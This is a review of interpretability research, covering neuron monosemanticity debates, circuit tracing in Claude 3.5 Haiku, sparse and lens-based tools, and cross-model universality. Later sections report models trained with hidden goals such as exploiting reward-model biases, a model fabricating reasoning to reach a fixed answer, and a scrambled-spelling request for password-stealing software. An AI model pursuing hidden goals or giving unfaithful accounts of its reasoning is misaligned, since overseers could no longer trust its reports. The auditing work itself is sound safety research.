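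The V account is convincing mainly because it makes predictions about things that are neither cats nor cars. One could easily invent a property that any two objects share, but it is harder to find one that also picks out flames and fireboats. Still, Cammarata needs more than two reinterpreted examples to show that superposition is rare.

In another experiment, his team tested superposition by cutting a layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and training the network again from scratch. If networks pack unrelated features together when they run short of neurons, those 10 should have been incomprehensible. According to Gao Yunyi, all of them were clear, and each covered more than before. One neuron for curves and loops, for example, covered what ten detectors for curves at different angles had covered in the original network. But the theory would not necessarily have predicted superposition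 in this layer. It is an early layer that detects simple shapes such as curves, which appear in almost every photograph, and the three-feature example shows that superposition works badly for features that are active much of the time.

Cammarata accepts that the deepest layers of InceptionV1 are messy, but he blames flaws in the design. When he used newer architectural improvements and kept the size and data the same, he judged 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, where he had once found almost none. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small ones might have a single car neuron, while large ones might have separate neurons for many kinds of car.

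For the remaining jobs, which seem unrelated, he proposes an explanation called recursive generalisation. As training goes on, a neuron begins responding to things close to those it already responds to, then to things close to those. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think they were unrelated.

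Modern language models use gated MLP blocks, whose neurons can have large negative activations as well as positive ones. Each neuron multiplies a fixed output direction, w, by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so a negative activation subtracts a multiple of w. Cammarata therefore counts each neuron's positive and negative sides separately and calls them poles. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related ones, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project he started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons in an older model interpretable, even by its loosest measure.

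These percentages depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata says the result changes with how many weak activations one includes. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The neuron that responds to "Iy" and "do it yourself" is harder to classify. The two share a history but no property visible in the text, so whether the neuron counts as polysemantic may depend on how strict the reader is. Cammarata says the exact score matters little and the important question is why things share a neuron.

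### Tests on language models

The following month, Cammarata's employer, the interpretability company Goodfire, published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which reports measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The researchers reasoned that neurons could be unusable as units in three ways: single neurons might have no identifiable role of their own, they might respond to too wide a variety of inputs, or nobody might be able to describe them well enough to predict what they do.

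First, they ranked the expert neurons at each token by the strength of their activation and set the weakest 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%, so for any one token, most of what these neurons contribute to the model's predictions comes from a small minority of strong activations. The increase looks larger in terms of training compute. By Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, which applies only loosely to such a model, training with a little over half the compute would also raise the loss by 2.9%.

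They then traced what drives each neuron and what later parts of the network do with its output, and grouped its strong activations by role. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare role related to tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are truly polysemantic, but that these have few enough roles to list.

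Finally, they had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them in ordinary language. Given a description, another model could tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text 95% of the time. That is a fairly easy test, since most random passages have nothing to do with what the neuron responds to. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its activation at each token with the other model's guess, based on the description alone. Where the neuron activates strongly, the guesses repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

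The 73% is impressive, but it can't be compared with the damage that autoencoders cause. An autoencoder replaces everything at one point in the network, including whatever it failed to explain. The descriptions replaced only one neuron's strong activations and left the rest of the model unchanged. Replacing all the neurons with guesses might introduce enough errors to make the model useless.

In related work from Anthropic's fellowship programme, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) takes up three standard objections to treating neurons as units of meaning. The objections are that one neuron fires on unrelated inputs, that representations seem to change from layer to layer, and that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output, as well as what makes it fire. They read its output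 direction with the J-lens, a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) that finds which concepts an internal state makes the model ready to put into words.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it makes the token "John" more likely. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. They partly agreed with the critics on the last objection. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

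The number of meanings a neuron appears to have can depend on the evidence used. The "John" neuron has two if one counts the subjects that activate it, but only one if one counts the words it promotes. The J-lens may also favour simple answers, since it is designed to find concepts that the model can express and could miss a contribution that corresponds to no word.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on the kind of practical tasks where autoencoders had disappointed Google DeepMind. Neurons chosen without labelled examples detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output directions to the residual stream changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that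 had been deliberately trained into a model.

### Replies to the neuron argument

Cammarata's essay drew attention far outside his field. *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised it and that an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history". OpenAI had also been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, so both companies had a commercial as well as a scientific interest in the essay.

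Other researchers were less enthusiastic. MIT Technology Review collected their views on 19 October in an article headed "We were looking at it wrong", which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture of interpretability much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thought it gave the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Cammarata himself said that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. Three weeks after Potts and Nanda commented, Tigges and colleagues published their measurements, which are better evidence against Potts's claim that the essay was little more than a hunch than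 against Nanda's view.

On 28 November a pseudonymous group tested the sparsity result on more models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, took 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Within each family of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for instance, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose:

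| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The group also noticed that Tigges and colleagues had not counted one expert, which processes every token. When that expert is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule, rather than 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends similar tokens to the same expert, so a neuron that receives only tokens about geography will look selective for geography.

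These results are consistent with Cammarata's claim about meaning, because a neuron can have one clear job whether or not thousands of others are active with it. He would also expect larger models to divide a broad job among more specialised neurons. But the results matter to anyone who hopes to understand a particular answer, because a list of 286,000 neurons for a single token doesn't explain the answer, even if each neuron is perfectly described. The group plans to test the 90% figure next.

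Another objection concerns the texts used to test neurons. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), by the pseudonymous testingthewaters, argues that a theory of neurons should predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations, since surprising behaviour was the reason for studying models' internals. It suggests testing neurons on gibberish, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. A useful explanation should also tell a researcher more than the prompt does, and "this neuron fires on text about Colorado" might not.

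### Superposition in the residual stream

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, offers a position that could satisfy both sides. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons.

The activation function treats each neuron separately, so a neuron's axis matters to the computation. No such function acts on the residual stream. Apart from some details of rescaling, its axes could all be rotated without changing what the model computes, as long as the weights that read from it and write to it were adjusted to match. There is therefore no reason to expect its individual numbers to mean anything.

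The stream is also much more crowded. GPT-3 has 49,152 neurons in each of its 96 layers, about 4.7 million in total, and they all write to a stream of only 12,288 numbers. Linsefors argues that the stream therefore needs compression far more than the neurons do, that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. She adds that a Goodfire method that splits MLP weights into simple parts found fewer working parts than there are neurons, though one would expect more if the neurons used superposition.

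If she is right, the 2024 autoencoder and the 2026 neuron studies did not really conflict. Anthropic used its autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet to find directions in the residual stream, which has no neurons. A neuron with a clear meaning writes to the stream in a direction with a clear meaning, but a researcher who sees only the stream has to work out which of several million neurons contributed to it.

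### Groups, planes and curves

Some of what a model represents may not correspond to any single neuron or direction. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The principal components accounted for more of what the network did, and people found them easier to understand. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026), Shafran, Geiger and Geva look for groups of neurons that are active together. This method stays tied to real parts of the network without requiring each part to mean something on its own.

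One example is the circle on which several models place the days of the week. If Monday is at 0 degrees, the position of the kth day after it is:

(cos(360° × k/7), sin(360° × k/7))

Moving forward two days is then a rotation of about 103 degrees, whatever the starting day. Joshua Engels, Eric Michaud and colleagues (2024) tested whether models use this circle to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They moved the activations to another day's position within the plane and left the rest unchanged. This changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing all of the layer's activations.

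Other shapes are more complicated. In 2025 Wes Gurnee, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in text of a fixed width. The model has to track how many characters are on the current line, and it represents the count as a position on a curve that winds through about six dimensions. The winding keeps neighbouring counts apart in a small space. On a straight line, 150 counts would have to be very close together, or the activations would have to become very large.

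An autoencoder applied to the same activations found ten items, each active over its own range of counts and overlapping with the next. None of the ten is wrong, but a larger dictionary could have divided the same curve into fifty pieces, so there is no single answer to how many features the model uses for counting. Michaud, Liv Gorton and Tom McGrath (2025) point out that an autoencoder might use most of a larger dictionary to divide a few curves ever more finely, and miss the rarer features.

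Neurons can also split a curve into pieces. Suppose one neuron responds to counts near 40 and another to counts near 50. Each is easy to describe, but a list of these descriptions leaves out that 40 is next to 50 and that the model can compare the count with the width of the line by rotating one curve relative to another. The curve is a better unit in such cases, but researchers have no general method for finding curves. They often start from autoencoder items or from a quantity they already expect, such as dates or lengths, and a flexible enough curve will fit almost any set of points.

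### What would settle the dispute

The disagreement is narrower than the titles of the essays suggest. Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, and Shone and Dunlap accept that a model spreads a fact over many neurons. The advocates of autoencoders never denied that some neurons have clear meanings, since Olah and colleagues described plenty of them in 2020. All of them treat interventions as better evidence than a plausible description. They disagree about why things that look unrelated share a neuron, and about how much of a model's behaviour one can explain from neurons taken one at a time.

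The two explanations of sharing make opposite predictions about which concepts share a neuron. Superposition works best for features that are rarely active together, since those seldom interfere. Recursive generalisation joins things that are close in meaning, which tend to turn up in the same texts. A researcher could train twenty copies of a model from different starting values, list the pairs of concepts that share a neuron in each, and check how often the concepts in each pair occur together in the training data. They should do so less often than chance if sharing is mostly superposition, and more often if Cammarata is right. If he is right, checkpoints saved during training should also show a neuron's response to one concept developing from its response to the other. The researcher would have to choose the concepts beforehand, because otherwise it would be too easy to find a connection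 between any two.

To find out which units explain the most, researchers could describe one layer of one model in terms of neurons, autoencoder items and curves, using the same total length of description for each. People who had not written the descriptions would choose the test texts, including the difficult kinds that testingthewaters suggests. A model that had seen only the descriptions would then predict all of the layer's activations at once, and the researchers would substitute its predictions for the real activations and measure the loss. Tigges and colleagues have done this for single neurons, in the range where the neurons are easiest to predict.

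## How far the computations have been traced

To explain how a network gets from a prompt to an answer, which even a perfect description of what a neuron responds to cannot do, researchers look for circuits. A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers test a proposed circuit by intervening on the network. If the circuit is sufficient for a task, the network should still do the task when they hold everything outside the circuit at its average activation. If the circuit is necessary, the network should fail when they hold the circuit itself at its average activation, although other components can compensate and hide the effect. The most demanding test is to predict the network's output after replacing a component with the formula it supposedly computes or giving it a new value.

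These checks do not settle where one circuit ends and another begins. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that this seemingly minor question is the deeper source of confusion, and that the field needs a clearer idea of what computation in a network consists of. The problem hardly arises in a network so small that one circuit does the whole job.

### Addition on five circles

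*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains nearly everything that one small transformer does. The model has one layer, 512 MLP neurons and a little under 230,000 parameters. Its task is to add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. After training on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, it answered the rest almost perfectly.

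The network turns the numbers into angles, whereas a person would probably add them and subtract 113 if the total was too big. For example, on a circle where each step of 1 is 14/113 of a full turn, or 44.6 degrees, the number 100 is at 140.2 degrees and 50 is at 70.1 degrees. Those angles add up to 210.3 degrees, which is where 37 is. The network doesn't have to subtract 113, because 113 steps make exactly 14 turns and lead back to 0.

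Write w for the angle of one step, and a and b for the two numbers. The embedding table supplies the sine and cosine of wa and wb, and the attention and MLP blocks combine them:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The output weights then give each possible answer, c, a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

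The right answer scores 1, the highest possible value. But on this circle an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, since eight steps make almost a full turn. The network therefore uses five circles with different step sizes and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, the scores are:

| Step, in 113ths of a turn | Right answer | 1 too high | 8 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
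| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing or removing parts of the network. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single circle, and replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Removing any one of the five circles from the output made the network much worse. Removing everything except the five circles lowered the loss by 70%, so most of what the account leaves out seems to be noise. The output weights read from the MLP along ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each circle. Removing those directions raised the loss to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability.

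The account also explains much of the network's grokking. The network had memorised its training examples by about 1,400 passes through the data, but did badly on new pairs until around 10,000. Nanda and colleagues measured how well it would have done at each stage using only the five circles, and found gradual improvement that began long before the jump in performance on new pairs. Training penalised large weights, and the circular method needs smaller weights than memorisation. The jump came when the circular method was already working and the penalty was removing the memorised answers. Networks trained without this penalty, or something similar, did not grok.

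The researchers found a change to training that prevents the mechanism, which partly explains why training produced it, something rarely known. But they could not predict when the jump would come. The analysis also took a lot of manual work, and its measures apply only to this task. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes a different algorithm, called "Pizza", that some transformers learn for the same task, so the task alone does not determine the method.

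### Induction heads

Researchers also understand a few circuits in language models fairly well, but each accounts for only a small part of what the model does. The best known circuit continues repeated text using attention heads, the parts of an attention block that each determine which earlier positions to read from and what to copy.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. In an early layer, one head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "Sally" carries the information that "Aunt" came just before. At the second "Aunt", a head in a later layer, called an induction head, attends to the position with that information and copies "Sally" from it, which makes "Sally" the likely next word. The method works even for a name that was not in the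 training data, because it depends only on what followed "Aunt" earlier in the text.

In 2022 Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic looked for induction heads in 34 models. The heads appeared during a short period of training, just when the models became much better at using earlier parts of their prompts. In small models without MLPs, interventions gave strong evidence that the heads caused the improvement. In larger models, the evidence was mostly that the heads and the improvement appeared together. Induction heads may therefore be part of how GPT-3 picks up tasks from examples, but nobody has traced that whole ability.

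### Tracing single prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Induction heads follow a rule that a researcher could guess. Anthropic developed attribution graphs to find circuits that nobody had guessed. In March 2025, it published results from applying them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model then in public use whose size Anthropic has not disclosed.

Ameisen and colleagues begin by training a replacement for the model's MLP neurons. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it reads the residual stream and predicts what the MLP blocks will add to it, rather than reconstructing its own input. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one. The version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token.

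The replacement is not accurate enough to use alone. A replacement for a smaller 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original on only half of a set of moderately difficult test prompts. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add error terms equal to the difference between the real MLP outputs and the predicted ones. They also make the attention heads read from the same positions as in the original model. These corrections guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the same output as Haiku, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

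With attention fixed, the influence of one feature on another is simple to calculate. The input to a feature t is the sum

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

where each a is the activation of an earlier feature and each w is the strength of its connection to t. Error terms and the tokens of the prompt contribute in the same way. Each term of the sum is an arrow in the graph. A short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers discard the least influential parts. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes while reducing the behaviour explained by 20%. They then group related features by hand and test the resulting story by changing those features in Haiku itself.

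In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph led from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The graph also had a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut as well as the two-step route.

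For 36 + 59, the graph had two main routes. One combined the rough sizes of the numbers to estimate that the sum was near 92. The other used a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that feature activated features for sums ending in 5. Together, the two routes gave 95.

The model needs an intermediate step, such as a stored table of digit pairs, because a unit that only adds up weighted inputs cannot recognise a sum in one step. If the unit is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, since those two pairs use the same four inputs, even though neither adds up to 5. Exclusive-or needs a hidden layer for a similar reason.

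The interventions on addition mostly worked as expected. Suppressing the features for a final 6 made Haiku answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. Suppressing the features for a final 9 should then have given 92, but it gave 91, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such numbers. A better test came from academic references, where the same digit-pair feature was active. The journal *Polymer* began in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the model changed the year to 1998.

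The researchers also found evidence that Haiku can choose a rhyming word before it starts a line, though they had expected it to choose only on reaching the end. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it wrote a different line, ending in "habit". In 25 other poems, they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time.

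The interventions changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself, which is strong evidence that the model can represent the end of a line before writing the rest. But the researchers found features that do this in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not always represent the ending in advance, or the replacement model may have lacked the relevant features.

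### A wrong account of its own arithmetic

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. But the graph for this longer prompt contained the same rough-estimate and digit-table features as before.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned the two skills in different ways. It learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, but it learned to add through whatever parameter changes lowered the loss, and nothing in training required its explanation to describe the mechanism it uses.

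One sum cannot show how often this happens, but the researchers found a related problem in the written working that models produce before an answer. In one case the model already had a target answer and worked backwards to invent an intermediate value that would lead to it. The working would have looked like an ordinary calculation to a reader. A model's account of its reasoning can be true, but someone has to check it against other evidence.

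### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so this does not mean that they can explain a quarter of what Haiku does. They say that even in the successful cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanism.

One reason is that error terms have arrows leading out of them but none leading in, so a trace that reaches one has to stop. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software, using scrambled spelling and random capitals, it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not find out what had led to the refusal. The method therefore failed on the kind of unusual input that worries people who test models for safety.

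Because the attention heads are held fixed, the graph also cannot show why a head read from one position rather than another. For the Aunt Sally text, it shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the new one, but not that the second "Aunt" was matched with the first, which is the central step for an induction head. When Haiku chose 1945 from a list of dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that it had marked option B as correct, but not how it had identified the right date.

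The graphs also normally omit inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can matter. In Haiku, features for being unable to answer a question are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents a fact about someone, a researcher may need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive.

Finally, the replacement may approximate the model's activations by a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the replacement and the model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were reasonably similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Their tests of particular circuits were also coarse, because they usually changed whole groups of features at once and chose the layer at which the change had the largest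 effect. Such tests can support the claim that Texas comes between Dallas and Austin, but they can't confirm every arrow in the graph.

### Simpler weights

Researchers can also train a model that is easier to understand from the start, instead of training a replacement. In November 2025 Leo Gao, Achyuta Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with weight-sparse transformers, in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They trained these models on Python code and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss.

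One task was to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has one neuron that detects any quotation mark and another that distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The circuit still worked when the researchers held everything else in the network at its average activation. When they removed the circuit's few connections, the network could no longer do the task.

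Their study of nested lists included an even better test. The model must close either one bracket or two, and it determines which by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Few explanations of networks have led researchers to correctly predict an unfamiliar mistake. But these models have at most tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they need far more computing than ordinary models of the same ability. Tracing their computations also doesn't explain the models people already use.

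Parameter decomposition is an attempt to split the weights of an ordinary trained network into simple parts. In the version that Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey of Goodfire published in 2025, each weight matrix is a sum of pieces that each read one direction in its input and write one direction in its output. A second network estimates which pieces matter for a given network input. The decomposition is trained to keep the original network's output the same when the other pieces are scaled down by random amounts, while using as few pieces as possible.

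This method is faithful to the network to some extent by design, because the pieces must add up to the real weights and the unneeded ones must be safe to remove in many combinations. The 2025 experiments recovered the right parts in toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew, such as a layer that stores five features in two dimensions. Goodfire has since applied the method to language models, and Linsefors's point that MLPs have fewer working parts than neurons comes from that work. Knowing the parts of an MLP does not yet explain how the whole model answers a question.

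### Internal states in words

Other tools give up some detail about mechanism in exchange for working on much larger models. One is the J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues used on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to turn internal states into ranked lists of words. They measure how a small change to the residual stream at one layer would change the final layer, at the same position and all later ones, and average this over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. For a state h, the lens is then:

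softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here W is the model's usual output matrix, and norm is a rescaling step. Averaging over many prompts picks out words that the state generally makes the model more likely to produce, rather than words it leads to in only one context.

In one example, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to count to five and introspect. Its output contained only the count, but the lens also showed the words "thoughts", "consciousness", "halfway" and "done". When the model was given code with a bug, the lens showed that the model had detected it. They call the states the lens can read a workspace, by analogy with a theory of consciousness in which many processes in the brain share a small amount of information. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

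Researchers tested the idea by suppressing these states. The model still wrote fluently and made many simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. They also predicted that training a model to talk about ethical principles when interrupted would improve its behaviour even when it was not interrupted. Its behaviour did improve, and removing the new states from the workspace largely undid the improvement.

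These interventions are good evidence that the model uses what the lens reads. But the lens mostly finds concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mainly noise in about the first third of the layers. Most of the model's features lie outside the workspace, and the lens doesn't show what steps produced a concept. In a commentary that Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, while *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failure on a much older and smaller model. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the method finds something significant, but warns that it is easy to read too much into explanations made after the fact.

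A model can also describe another model's activations in sentences. In December 2025, Adam Karvonen, James Chua and colleagues published *Activation Oracles*, in which they trained language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them. They worked with open models of roughly 8 to 70 billion parameters. They tested the oracles on models with planted secrets, such as a word the model would hint at but never say, and the oracles could often name the secret from the activations.

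A planted secret makes a good test because the researchers know the right answer. Without one, the oracle's answer is hard to check, since it may be a guess based on what the activations reveal about the prompt. A fluent answer can still be wrong, as Haiku's account of its arithmetic was. Part of the survey by Barez and colleagues covers ways to validate what models report about themselves.

### How much of a large model is explained

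Estimates of how much has been traced differ enormously, partly because they are shares of different things. Cammarata writes that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, while Lindsey and colleagues' figure of a quarter is a share of prompts. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the field's progress at "not even one-thousandth" of the level of an engineer's knowledge of the gears in a machine, but says that nobody calculated the figure. Anthropic gave no number in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, but wrote that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

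Researchers could label most of a model's parts accurately and still be unable to explain most of its behaviour. For example, they know which digits the digit-pair feature responds to and how it affects the answer, and they have confirmed both by intervention. But they do not know in general how the model recognises that a journal reference or a table of costs calls for addition, or how it finds the numbers to add. Other parts of the model carry out those steps, and those parts may also have accurate labels.

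Networks also have far more connections than parts. In the largest Gemma 3 model, inneratom-ai counted 286,000 neurons per token, which form about 41 billion pairs. Describing the neurons does not show which pairs matter to a particular answer.

Small mistakes in the labels can also add up. If an explanation relied on 200 descriptions, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, all 200 would be right only 13% of the time. Networks tolerate some errors, so this is too pessimistic as a forecast. But even in arithmetic, where they could check every case, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature meant "the sum ends in 5" when it meant "6 + 9". They expect such mistakes to be worse for features related to refusals, which come in dozens of similar kinds.

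So Cammarata could be right about neurons even if his essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field, as Jacob Hilton says. None of these estimates comes from a test that could give a meaningful percentage for behaviour. In such a test, outsiders would choose a broad sample of prompts, and researchers would use their explanations to predict how untried interventions would change the answers.

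Some researchers have stopped aiming for a complete explanation. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on safety problems and measuring progress on them.

The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues is also cautious about the whole field. They point out that developers keep making systems more powerful although nobody fully understands how they work, can be sure of controlling them, or knows what they will do in new circumstances. They use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. They review methods for editing, steering and monitoring models, but say it is unclear whether present methods are suitable and sufficient for the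 most serious failures. They list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks, and treat interpretability as one method among many.

### Looking for planted flaws

One practical test of partial understanding is whether it helps an auditor find a flaw deliberately trained into a model. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model with the hidden goal of exploiting known biases in the system that scored its answers during training. One of these biases favoured chocolate in recipes, and when they asked for the best ingredient to put in soup, the model answered "chocolate". Features related to the biases were active in every conversation with a user, even when the subject had nothing to do with the biases. Suppressing these features changed the answer to "vegetables".

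Those researchers knew about the goal before they started. In March 2025 Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model with the same kind of goal to four teams without telling them what it was. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. Sparse autoencoders helped, but the successful teams also searched the training data and studied the model's behaviour.

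Later tools have also found traces of planted flaws. The J-lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to seek high scores from its scoring system, and "secretly" and "trick" in one that tended to write malicious code. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron's weights in a retrained model with those of the same neuron in the original, and used the differences to find hidden behaviours. They also examined models trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking, and found that most of the training methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

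*AuditBench* (2026) reported less encouraging results. It built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and had an AI agent investigate them with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent the model prompts and returned its replies. Some tools that worked well on their own barely helped the agent.

These tools have therefore helped auditors, but mostly with flaws that were planted deliberately, often by narrow training that leaves strong traces. An accidental flaw may be harder to find, and nobody would know to look for it. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss a dangerous computation, so finding nothing wrong with a model would be only slight evidence that the model was safe.

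## Whether separately trained models learn the same representations

Most of these findings come from a single model. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds with the help of a table of digit pairs, but another company's model may not. If separately trained models learn similar representations, researchers can apply what they learn about one model to others, and the representations presumably depend more on the data, or on the world the data describe, than on any designer's choices. If the models differ, the details of training matter more.

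Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, distinguish several ways models can be alike: they can give the same outputs, follow the same steps, hold the same information in their activations, or have individual parts that do the same jobs. The two exclusive-or networks share only their outputs. Barez and colleagues call it weak universality when models converge on the same algorithms and strong universality when their representations converge too. They consider strong universality less well supported.

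### Comparing two sets of activations

Researchers compare two networks by giving them the same inputs and calculating, for each network, how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs. This produces two tables of similarities, which they then compare. They can't compare the networks number by number, because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary and one network may be wider than the other. The tables are the same size whatever the widths of the networks.

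One way to compare the tables is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which depends mostly on the few directions along which activations vary most. Another is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which ranks all the pairs by distance and correlates the two rankings. The mutual nearest-neighbour score looks only at the k inputs closest to each input:

score for one input = (neighbours that appear in both networks' lists) / k

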